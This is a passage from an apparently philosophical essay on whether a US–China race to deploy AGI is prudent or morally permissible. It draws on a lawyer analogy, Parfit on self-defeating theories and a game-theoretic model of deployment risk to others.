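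Kennan's comparison with a lawyer does not show that rivalry between countries leads to fair results. In a trial, each lawyer puts her own client first, and the result is often fairer than if both tried to be neutral, because a judge enforces rules that neither lawyer wrote. A lawyer may not bribe the jury, for example, however much it would help her client. No judge stands above the United States and China, so their rivalry has no similar tendency to produce a fair result, and they would have to agree on the rules themselves.

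According to Parfit, a theory that gives everyone the same aims cannot be self-defeating in this way. If both governments wanted what was best for all people and both succeeded, their success could not make things worse by their own standard. But *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024), a working paper, argues that even the most plausible moral theories are sometimes self-defeating in this way.

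Whoever is right about the theory, impartial governments could still race if each believed that its own superintelligence would be safer than the other's. They would agree completely about what mattered but disagree about the facts, so they would still need inspectors despite their better motives.

### Would a sound prudential case be enough?

Even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are wrong and racing would serve the national interest, it would not follow that racing is permissible. Robbing a bank can be prudent for a thief who is sure of escaping, but he still has no right to the money.

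Tan's model shows how large the difference can be by comparing the players with a social planner who counts both players' losses. In the earlier example, AGI has a 20% chance of causing each player a loss of 1,000. The leader can expect to gain from deploying it once it is worth more than 262.5, but the planner would wait until it was worth more than 512.5.

If AGI is worth 400, for example, the leader can expect to gain 110 by deploying it, while the follower can expect to lose 200. Deployment makes the two worse off by a combined 90, even though the leader has fully accounted for the danger to itself. A planner who also considered countries outside the race would require an even larger prize before deploying AGI, unless those countries shared in it. A leader that weighs its own risk carefully therefore still needs to consider the risk to others.

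A sound prudential case would still have some moral weight. People may usually protect themselves even when they could do more good by helping someone else, and nobody would require Americans to accept enslavement to spare foreigners a tiny risk. So if racing were necessary for America's survival, that would be part of a case for permitting it, but the case would also have to show that the risk to everyone else was small enough and that there was no safer way to protect Americans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's arguments about danger and cooperation would therefore remain relevant to the moral case even if they failed to show that racing was imprudent.

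Treating the government as an agent does not remove this requirement. A lawyer may do things for a client that she would not do for a stranger, but she gains no right to do what the client has no right to do. If an ordinary American may not expose a Kenyan family to a 5% risk of death to make herself safer, she cannot authorise her government to do it for her. States have some powers that individuals lack, such as the power to tax and to punish, but they mostly use them on people who live under their laws and, in a democracy, can vote to change those laws. The Kenyan family cannot vote in the United States.
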